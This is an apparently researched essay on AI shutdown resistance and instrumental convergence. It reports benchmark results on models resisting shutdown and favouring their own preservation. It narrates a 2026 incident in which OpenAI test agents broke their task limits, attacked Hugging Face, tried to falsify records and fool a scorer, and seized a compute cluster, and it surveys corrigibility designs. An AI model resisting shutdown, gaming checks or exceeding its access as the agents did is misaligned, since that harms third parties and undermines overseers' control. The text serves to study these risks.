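InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues released in 2025, covers a wider range of behaviour. It consists of 76 written scenarios in six categories, including avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring and self-replication. It tests what a model proposes or endorses in its answer, so the model doesn't have to carry anything out.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used the benchmark to test how much a short addition to the prompt could change the results. The first addition prioritised completing the objective without interruption and encouraged the model to keep its ability to act. The second required openness and compliance with human overrides. For the larger instruction-trained model from the Qwen3 family, another language model judged that 81.69 per cent of answers favoured an instrumental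 goal with the first addition and 2.82 per cent with the second. For the same model before instruction training, the share fell only from 60 to about 25 per cent.

This is good evidence that prompts control these models' behaviour and that instruction training strengthens that control. It is weak evidence about what the models would do with neither addition to the prompt, since Hoscilowicz compared only the two opposite additions. A model that protects its ability to act when a prompt encourages it to may just be following instructions. Small differences between models mean little here, because each model answered each scenario once and a single answer changes the rate by more than a percentage point.

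### Newer models in 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in October. In each test, the researchers cut off a recording of an agent's work, inserted a request to stop and observed the model's response. The recordings came from two sets of programming tasks and from real developers' conversations with a coding agent. Testing the seven models on 50 recordings from each of these three sources, with six wordings of the request and ten places to interrupt, gave 63,000 tests. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

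Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent in the developers' conversations. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, where failures were most common. It also includes a smaller run without the signature check and a test in which the agent read fake shutdown requests in files or data and was supposed to keep working.

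| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check (per cent) | Failed to stop, without it (per cent) | Fake requests that stopped it, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Some of what looks like resistance is therefore probably caution. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the stop requests it could not verify, but it also ignored almost every fake one, and it always stopped on these tasks when it could check the signature. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely refused to stop, but an outsider could easily have stopped it.

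Caution doesn't explain all of the failures, because about 61 per cent of those in the developers' conversations came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had finished its repair but not submitted it. In 18.5 per cent of the failures in those conversations, though, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than a refusal.

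These rates are far below Palisade's highest, but we can't conclude that models have become more willing to accept shutdown, because Palisade's models could tamper with the off-switch, while these could only respond to a request. As Biyani and colleagues point out, a model that manipulated its operators into never sending a request would get a perfect score. The low rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 are encouraging, given how often earlier OpenAI and xAI models resisted. To find out whether the newer models have improved, someone would have to run the same tampering test on both generations.

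*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026) places a model in two opposing roles and checks whether its judgements change in favour of its own preservation. Of the 23 models tested, most of those trained to follow instructions showed this bias more than 40 per cent of the time. They tended to accept upgrades from their own model family and resist better ones from competitors. The bias was smaller when models had more time to reason or when the successor was presented as a continuation of the same model. The scenarios are stylized, and the test doesn't show the motives behind the models' choices.

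### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers thought apes were close to mastering language. Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted some of the signs, and that much of the rest was repeated begging for food.

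Summerfield and colleagues argue that many of the AI studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack hypotheses and control conditions, or never define what would count as scheming, and that researchers often describe the results in terms of intentions that the evidence doesn't establish. They compare shutdown tests to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then saying that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between the two, and they argue that a model ordered both to finish its maths and to shut down faces the same kind of conflict. They object to the blackmail scenario because Anthropic closed off the alternatives and put the model under strong pressure.

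They anticipate the objection that a single example is enough if the worst case would be terrible, and answer that only repeated tests can separate a stable tendency from a chance response to odd circumstances, much as one wrong call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. Another objection is that a capable model is dangerous whatever its tendencies. They answer that the danger is very different if the model is fully compliant, because people can then tell it what to do.

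That last answer is the least convincing, because Opus 4 kept leaking documents after it was directly ordered not to. The complaint about controls applies less to Anthropic's study than to many others, since that study removed each motive separately and then both together. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that their criticisms don't apply to every paper and that the field has examples of good practice. But they are right that a dramatic story can make ordinary confusion look like a plot, and the DeepMind rerun shows how much a few careful comparisons can change the interpretation.

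### Telling a goal from a role or a habit

A single run can't show which explanation is correct, but the explanations predict different responses when an experimenter changes the test.

| Change to the test | If the model is protecting a goal | If it is playing a role | If it has a habit of finishing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has already finished | Resistance stops | It continues if the story calls for it | Resistance stops |
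| Someone cancels the task | Resistance stops | It depends on the story | Resistance continues |
| A successor will do the job equally well | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue | Resistance continues |
| Detection becomes much more likely | Resistance falls | It changes little | It changes little |
| The same conflict appears in a dull setting | It changes little | Resistance falls | It changes little |

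No single explanation fits all the existing results. In the DeepMind test, models that had finished their task always accepted shutdown, which is evidence against a wish to survive for its own sake but is consistent with either pursuing a goal or continuing a task out of habit. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, models stopped most often when the message said that the team that requested the task had cancelled it. A blind habit should have kept them going, though that message also gave a better reason to stop than a bare order did. The prospect of a like-minded successor reduced blackmail to zero in GPT-4.1 but only from 96 to 86 per cent in Claude Opus 4.

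The habit explanation has some direct support. Many reasoning models learn from tasks with automatic scoring, so they may act as if a hidden grader would score their answers. A commenter on Palisade's post tested this by telling o4-mini and codex-mini that, once a shutdown notice appeared, they would earn points for shutting down instead of for the maths. With the best of these prompts, adding a warning that the model would never run again made no appreciable difference. The commenter had used the same two models to refine the prompts, so the result needs an independent check.

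Imitation is harder to isolate because models learn from so much human writing. In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to protect other AI models, and did so more when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human concern for others. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows one way to study such learning. It trained models on examples that argue against replacement because it would waste experience and unfinished work, then tested them in 36 longer conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. In one conversation, the model clearly argued that it should be kept, but didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

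A model that acts from imitation or habit can still do harm. If it resists shutdown competently, its operators are no safer because it learned to do so from stories. The reason for its behavior matters mainly for predicting what it will do in new circumstances. When an obstacle is unfamiliar and the usual response no longer works, a habit should break down, whereas a model pursuing a goal should look for another way.

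Varying the risk of detection would be a particularly useful test, because the agent in the off-switch example disables the switch only when its operators are unlikely to catch it. If a model's behaviour changed with that risk in the same way across many kinds of task, without dramatic language in the prompt, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal-derived motive than a high rate in one scenario. Experimenters could then repeat the test with a goal they had trained into the model and never mentioned in the prompt. An instruction in the prompt might not override such a goal so easily.

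## Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents went past their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents met obstacles that nobody had planned, unlike those in the shutdown and blackmail tests, which experimenters chose. During a routine test of their hacking skills, about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a long technical report on the attack on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also long and published the same day, describes what three outside investigators found in six days at OpenAI's offices. METR is a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and one of the investigators came from another such group, Redwood Research.

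### The task and its limits

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems. In each problem, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack at their best, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. To contain the agents, it ran each one in isolation, without direct access to the internet or contact with the others. The agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

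OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95 per cent of those that joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Many of the problems were probably impossible, though nobody had intended this. There are 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent have no solution that uses the specified weakness. In the off-switch example, an agent that left the switch alone still had a 72 per cent chance of success, but an agent with an impossible task has no chance if it keeps to the rules. If it cares only about the result, any forbidden plan that might work is better. The unsolved problems made up 22 per cent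 of the test but 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed with one another.

### From a request for help to an attack

On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a message where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by July 13 about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

On the first night, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but most held back from using it. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags. Most of what they did next, including the attack, was an attempt to get past a check that did not exist. An agent acts on what it believes is in its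 way, so removing a barrier is not enough to make the agent safe if it still believes the barrier is there.

Hundreds of agents split the work of fooling the scorer. Some tried to alter the records of their actions, and others tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version. One agent sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Tomašev and colleagues had feared that a patchwork of agents could do this.

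The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might contain clues about the scorer. On July 11, hundreds of them stopped working on other projects to join the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part, some only briefly. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

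Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on July 20, after an alert about activity in its systems. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model. METR found no sign that the agents had, by July 13, discovered a general way to beat the scorer.

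### What the agents were after

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR thinks most of them were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Its investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
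|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Getting credentials or shared computing infrastructure | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the primary motive for around 60 of the 100, and solutions or records for around 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and found these two motives hard to tell apart. The difference matters little to the argument about obstacles, because with either motive the agents attacked a company in order to pass a test. The motive in the third row is closest to Bostrom's convergent goal of acquiring resources. Agents often joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help, hoping that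 more access would prove useful.

The counts are also rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the labelling. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model was misleading them. OpenAI also chose the dates that METR examined and could remove non-public information from METR's text, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. These limits make the percentages less certain than the broad course of events, on which the two accounts largely agree.

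### How far the incident fits the argument

The agents often could not achieve the result they were given while staying within their limits, and their reasons for crossing those limits came from the task. Nobody had given them a goal involving Hugging Face.

The agents also understood that they were crossing a limit. In METR's transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that decided it was an intended part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts make it hard to believe a suggestion in Fortune (2026), published in July before METR's investigation, that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating.

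In the off-switch calculation, an aversion to causing harm protects people only if it outweighs what the agent expects to gain. In most of these agents, the aversion seems to have been too weak. One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the other agents for permission to email a dataset's owner and politely request access. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent obeyed. It would have been hard to predict that agents breaking into a company's servers would refuse to send a misleading email.

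Some agents weighed risks much as the calculation assumes. One prepared an experiment on the scorer that might have spoiled its own result. It estimated that the experiment had a less than 5 per cent chance of helping and a risk of perhaps more than 20 per cent, so it dropped the plan.

Other agents did the opposite, and their behaviour is strong evidence against a drive to survive. Several projects needed an agent to try something that would probably end its run, and agents volunteered. One went ahead after a coordinator told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath". Many volunteers believed they had already failed their tasks, so they had little to lose, but at least one had a very large budget left and agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. The agent that had left the first message gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time, as Bostrom predicted in his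 exception for an agent whose replacement can do the job.

The simple version of the argument doesn't explain why an agent would give up its own chances to help agents with different tasks. Training explains this better. OpenAI had rewarded the research model for working with other agents through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off.

Each agent's goal also ended with its task, but the group's projects lasted longer because agents left instructions and tools that others used after those agents had finished. An attempt to fool the scorer could therefore continue for days.

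The agents rarely described people as obstacles in their reasoning. When agents planned to alter their records, they wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. One agent wrote an innocent description for a harmful change to Hugging Face's code. Another considered keeping a method from the rest of the group, in case overuse led someone to fix the fault. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none that tried. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials.

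This is only partly reassuring, because people did very little to get in the agents' way. OpenAI did not step in during the attack. When Hugging Face cut the agents off, the agents that METR quotes assumed that a password had expired or a service was overloaded, and they waited or told the other agents. They may never have realized that a person had stopped them. We therefore learn little from the incident about what such agents would do if they knew someone was about to switch them off.

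### Faulty tests and unintended behaviour

If the people running a test mistakenly tell an agent that a real company's computers are part of an exercise, the agent may attack those computers while believing it is doing what they asked. Correcting the instructions would solve that problem. OpenAI's test also had faults. It contained impossible tasks, and its computers shared a service through which agents could reach one another. But the instructions were clear about which weakness to use, and the agents knew they were ignoring them. Fixing the test might have prevented this attack without changing the agents' tendency to ignore instructions.

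Agents had shown that tendency before the test. On May 8, during training, an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it could not reach tried to break through to the internet to get them. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note asking others to upload it. These were ordinary office and research tasks, unrelated to hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several such signals or failed to act on them. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI replaced the service the agents were misusing, which erased their messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day new agents had set up another message board.

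The new agents could not remember the old board, but they ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the board existed. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around limits. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no setting for this. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. Such unauthorized probing became more common over the course of one of the training runs that produced the research model. This is reward misspecification, like the tomato agent's bucket, but the model learned a much more general lesson, which was to look for a way around the limits when a task seemed blocked.

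OpenAI points out that the agents lacked the safeguards its customers' systems have. In a later experiment, agents given the instructions and software that come with OpenAI's products were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. This result agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that clear instructions can stop a model from resisting shutdown, and it is the best evidence that the behaviour can be controlled.

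A low rate for each agent protects less when there are many agents, however. If only one agent in 10,000 would ever start a forbidden message board, there is still about an 86 per cent chance that at least one of 20,000 agents working independently will do so. In July, nearly all the agents already on the board joined the attack once it began. Better instructions should also make agents less willing to join, so the result could be much less serious than in July, though we can't tell from OpenAI's figure how much less.

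### Whether it resembled an attempt at takeover

Paul Christiano gave the most alarming interpretation in November 2026, in the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, but was speaking for himself. He uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. According to a summary published with the text of the lectures, the hack "followed almost the same arc an AI takeover attempt would", except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

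Events after the attack give the comparison some support. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a computer cluster in OpenAI's own research environment. Some of them ran on a different research model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. By then, agents had crossed a limit, gained access to new resources, coordinated in secret, tried to falsify the evidence and taken over part of the system testing them.

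Christiano expects that the same reasoning could extend to people. Freedom Bunker's *"That's Terrifying"* (2026) quotes him as warning that "future agents may end up treating humans as another obstacle" and would then begin to consider how to overcome it. A month earlier, in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he described the harms from this and similar events as very small, but thought they might become irreversible with much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks.

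He also mentioned a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* (2026), an agent based on Anthropic's Claude tried to put malicious code into an open-source software package. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI treats the incidents involving the institute as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If they are separate, they can't show that the attack was more serious than it seemed, but they make it less plausible that only one unusual model behaves this way. METR says that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

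OpenAI disagrees with Christiano about how much the incident reveals. It calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. According to Fortune, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do. *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), published by the Polish technology site Spider's Web, takes Christiano's warning seriously but points out that no model tried to exterminate anyone.

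The journalist Fareed Zakaria, quoted in Common Dreams, says AIs are trying to succeed in any way they can, and rejects the description of them as "going rogue". His account fits the July agents well and is consistent with the argument about obstacles, which has never depended on AIs rebelling. Zakaria concludes that a goal, enough intelligence and enough access to the world are sufficient for harm.

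OpenAI's case is stronger for the scale of the attack than for the behaviour behind it. The 700-agent operation depended on unusual conditions, including a very large test with long running times. But agents had been crossing limits in much more ordinary tasks since May, and OpenAI's own review shows that training had made this more common. Christiano's extrapolation is also uncertain, because an agent that learns to get around a scorer may not treat people the same way. The veto on the email suggests that some of these agents were more reluctant to deceive a person than to attack a machine. METR's terms of reference excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

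## Designs that would take away the reason to remove obstacles

OpenAI found that better instructions made its agents far less likely to break into infrastructure. But an instruction only gives an agent something to weigh against its task, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions too. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs in which an agent would have no reason to disable its off-switch, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. Most of these designs target the fourth step of the argument, which says that most goals give a system a reason to remove obstacles. Others keep people from counting as obstacles, or are meant to produce a system with no goal.

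### Small goals and limited effort

The simplest idea is to give the agent a target it can reach, so it has no use for the whole Earth. Bostrom's example of an agent that must make exactly 32 paperclips shows why this may not be enough. The target limits how many paperclips the agent wants, but not how much effort it puts into making sure it has them.

Whether the agent has reason to disable its off-switch depends on what it can still lose. An agent might be 99 per cent sure that it has made its 32 paperclips, and able to become almost certain with a few more checks. If its operators would melt down the paperclips after catching it tampering with the switch, tampering is worthwhile only when the risk of discovery is below 1 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in the removal calculation, where the job was still unfinished. But if they would only switch it off, it loses nothing by being caught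 and should tamper even if it is unlikely to succeed. Giving the agent a deadline has a similar weakness. An agent that cares about nothing after six o'clock has no reason to be running at seven, but until six it is in the same position as Russell's coffee robot.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed limiting the search for a plan instead of the goal. The agent in her paper *Quantilizers* (2016) starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a human assistant might follow. It ranks them by expected utility, keeps the best 1 per cent, say, and picks one of those at random. Suppose one in a million of the ordinary plans disables the off-switch, and that plan scores highest. An agent that always takes the best plan will choose it every time, but the quantilizer will choose it one time in 10,000, because keeping only the top hundredth makes any plan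 at most a hundred times as likely. The agent's average harm is therefore also at most a hundred times that of picking an ordinary plan at random, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful.

This protection depends on the ordinary actions being safe. If they come from a model that attacks other companies' computers one time in ten, a quantilizer that keeps the best tenth could attack every time. The risk also adds up over a long job, since a 1-in-10,000 chance at each of 1,000 decisions comes to nearly 10 per cent. And a quantilizer can't do much better than the best ordinary plans, so it is a poor way to get superhuman results. Engineers already do something similar with large language models when they generate a hundred answers and keep the one with the highest score. They do this to get better answers, so its wide use doesn't test whether the method stops an agent from removing obstacles.

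Another approach subtracts points for side effects. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli tested a version of this in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Their agent has a main task and a set of unrelated goals, which may be chosen at random. Before each action, it estimates how much the action would change its ability to achieve those other goals, compared with doing nothing, and it loses points for any change. Smashing a vase would reduce that ability, and disabling an off-switch would increase it. The agent loses points in both cases, so the penalty discourages gaining power as well as causing damage.

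In the removal calculation, an agent with a 5 per cent risk of discovery left the switch alone only if the penalty for interfering was more than about 0.09. If disabling the switch raises the agent's average chance of achieving its other goals from 0.5 to 0.8, a rate of 0.3 points for each point of change gives a penalty of 0.09, which is just enough. Developers have to set this rate without knowing what actions the agent will find. If they set it too low, the penalty won't prevent harm, and if they set it too high, the agent will hardly do anything. The penalty also applies to changes people want, such as a cure for a disease, and an agent might avoid it by building a second agent that isn't penalised. Turner and his co-authors tested their agents in small grid worlds, and a later study used a more complex game, but even that is much simpler than the conditions a large model with internet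 access would face.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) challenges the sixth step, that people may be among the obstacles. It models a robot that aims to do what is good for a particular person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

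Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks first, and she knows which kind of action it is, she will allow the good one and stop the bad one, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, because her answer may prevent a bad choice.

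Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot never does worse by leaving the decision to a rational person, and does better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The proof requires the robot to treat the person's decision as evidence about what is good for her. If it treated her pressing the switch as a random event, it would learn nothing by waiting.

The person may also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e. Asking is still better than stopping if e is below about 0.43. The table repeats the calculation for robots that are more confident in the action.

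| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a person who never errs | Asking is best if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43 per cent |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18 per cent |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2 per cent |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 per cent |

When the person errs more often than this, the robot in the top row switches itself off. The robots in the rows below act without asking, and one that is completely certain does so if she makes any mistakes at all. Sometimes we would want a machine to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. We would be less happy with a machine that considered all of us too unreliable to make that decision.

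A robot that has no idea what people want is useless to them, so designers can't solve this by making it as unsure as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. In their model, the person is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this another way, it might disable the off switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

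The person in this game knows everything the robot knows, which is unlikely with a very capable system. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. All four combinations are equally likely.

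If the assistant always asks the person, her best policy is to allow the code on the new system and refuse it on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant therefore has a reason to act without asking her, even though it wants exactly what she wants and she never makes a mistake. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer to her less often.

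She is better off in this example, so the assistant's behaviour is no threat to her. But people who see an agent bypass its off-switch can't easily tell whether it did so for their benefit. The off-switch game therefore gives an uncertain machine a good reason to defer, but doesn't guarantee that it always will. These are also mathematical results about idealized players. A developer would still have to train a large model to be uncertain about human preferences in the right way, and to stay uncertain as it learned more.

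### Why a good goal may not protect the off-switch

If a machine is no longer uncertain about its goal, it may have reason to neutralize people's power to override it, even if it cares about them. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark treats that power as a hindrance to any settled goal and calculates how little a machine might lose by manipulating its overseers if its goal is the total welfare of humanity.

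Suppose 800 of the world's 8 billion people, or one ten-millionth of the population, can override the machine. Even if the machine counts their welfare as completely lost once it has manipulated them, it gains overall if the manipulation secures more than one ten-millionth of its goal. Removing the incentive to manipulate when 1 per cent of the goal is at stake would require giving the override to 1 per cent of humanity, or 80 million people.

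These figures assume that welfare adds up across people, that the harm stays with the overseers, and that fully achieving the goal is worth exactly as much as the population's total welfare. Clark stipulates the last assumption without evidence. If the goal treated deceiving an overseer as a serious wrong, that wrong could outweigh the gain. A machine that expected its overseers to catch its errors would also lose something by silencing them, however few they were. The calculation is therefore a weak forecast of what a benevolent machine would do, but it gives designers a good reason to deal with shutdown directly instead of assuming that a good goal will solve the problem.

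### Agents that accept being switched off

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong asked what kind of agent would let its makers correct it even if they had given it the wrong goal. Such an agent is called corrigible. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they set four requirements:

- It tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
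- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system evolves.

One approach they studied makes the agent indifferent to the button. Suppose continuing to run is worth 0.9 to the agent and being shut down is worth nothing. Its designers add a bonus of 0.9 to any outcome where somebody presses the button, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a press. If the bonus is too large, the agent will try to get someone to press the button. Even with the right bonus, the agent has no reason to repair a broken button or to put one in any new agent it builds, so the approach meets the first requirement but not the last two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching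 itself off.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the assumption that an agent's preferences must fit a utility function. An agent can have a gap in its preferences, like the woman who preferred neither the Fabergé egg nor her wedding album. Thornley wants an agent that has such a gap between any two runs of different lengths but still cares how well it does within a run of any given length. For example, if it can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long one, it picks a length at random and then collects the best coin available in that run.

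In practice, an agent can usually affect only the probability of an early shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will then score each option by adding up how well it does at every possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that its operators will end the run early, leaving it with 2 points instead of 4. Interfering with the switch would cut this chance to 1 per cent but use up 0.1 points' worth of effort whether or not the run ends early. An agent that maximizes expected utility compares 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6 with 0.01 × 1.9 + 0.99 × 3.9 = 3.88, and interferes. Thornley's agent compares 2 + 4 = 6 with 1.9 + 3.9 = 5.8, and leaves the switch alone. It behaves roughly as we might if we were certain that nothing we did could change our chances of dying at any moment.

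In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to behave like this. Each agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds, choosing a short or long run each time. The normal reward is the share the agent collects of the points available in a run of that length, so a long run has no built-in advantage. The agent gets less reward for a length it has chosen often. If it chose the long run in both of the first two rounds, for instance, another long run earns 0.9 times the normal reward, while a short run earns about 1.11 times. Since the agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, its best policy is to choose at random.

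Cullen and colleagues first trained agents to collect coins on grids of up to 25 squares, where pressing a button delayed the shutdown. On new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for choosing at random whether to delay the shutdown, and they collected about three quarters of the available coins. That share was 11 or 18 per cent larger than the share collected by agents with ordinary training, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from relying too heavily on the grids they had trained on.

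The latest results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* come from two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After the training, the models faced a new kind of question in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Qwen's average probability of paying dropped by about half, from 0.62 to 0.30, while Llama's went down from 0.42 to 0.23. Paying was the most likely answer to more than half of the questions before training, but afterwards to only 1 per cent of them for Qwen and none for Llama.

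This is encouraging, because the models had not trained on questions of this kind. But a model that fully met Thornley's aim would not give up anything to influence its shutdown, and Qwen still had a nearly one-in-three chance of doing so. Both models are also much smaller than the leading ones, and answering questions about a game is very different from doing a job that lasts for days. Biyani and colleagues, including Thornley, say their shutdown tests make it possible to compare different interventions, so researchers could use them to check whether this training helps a model in the middle of real programming work.

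Most rival proposals have less evidence. Cullen and colleagues found only two others with experimental support. One, from Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, changes the learning process so that interruptions don't distort what an agent learns. The other trains agents to act as if they could refuse a shutdown request without giving anything up, but to accept any request that people actually make.

### What Thornley's agents might give up

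*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that agents trained this way would be less useful. Thorstad imagines a grid where the game ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins. Thornley's agent presses it only half the time, even if the extra steps would let it collect a thousand more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure usefulness by the total number of coins, and say that an agent that always chose the longer run would be liable to resist shutdown.

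The objection is strong for these small games, where the agent decides how long it will run. It may be weaker in the real world, where Thornley's agent doesn't have to make that choice at random. The loss there would come mainly when the agent ought to protect itself. A delivery robot that ignored its chances of being destroyed might not get out of the way of a truck, so its makers would have to teach it to avoid trucks some other way.

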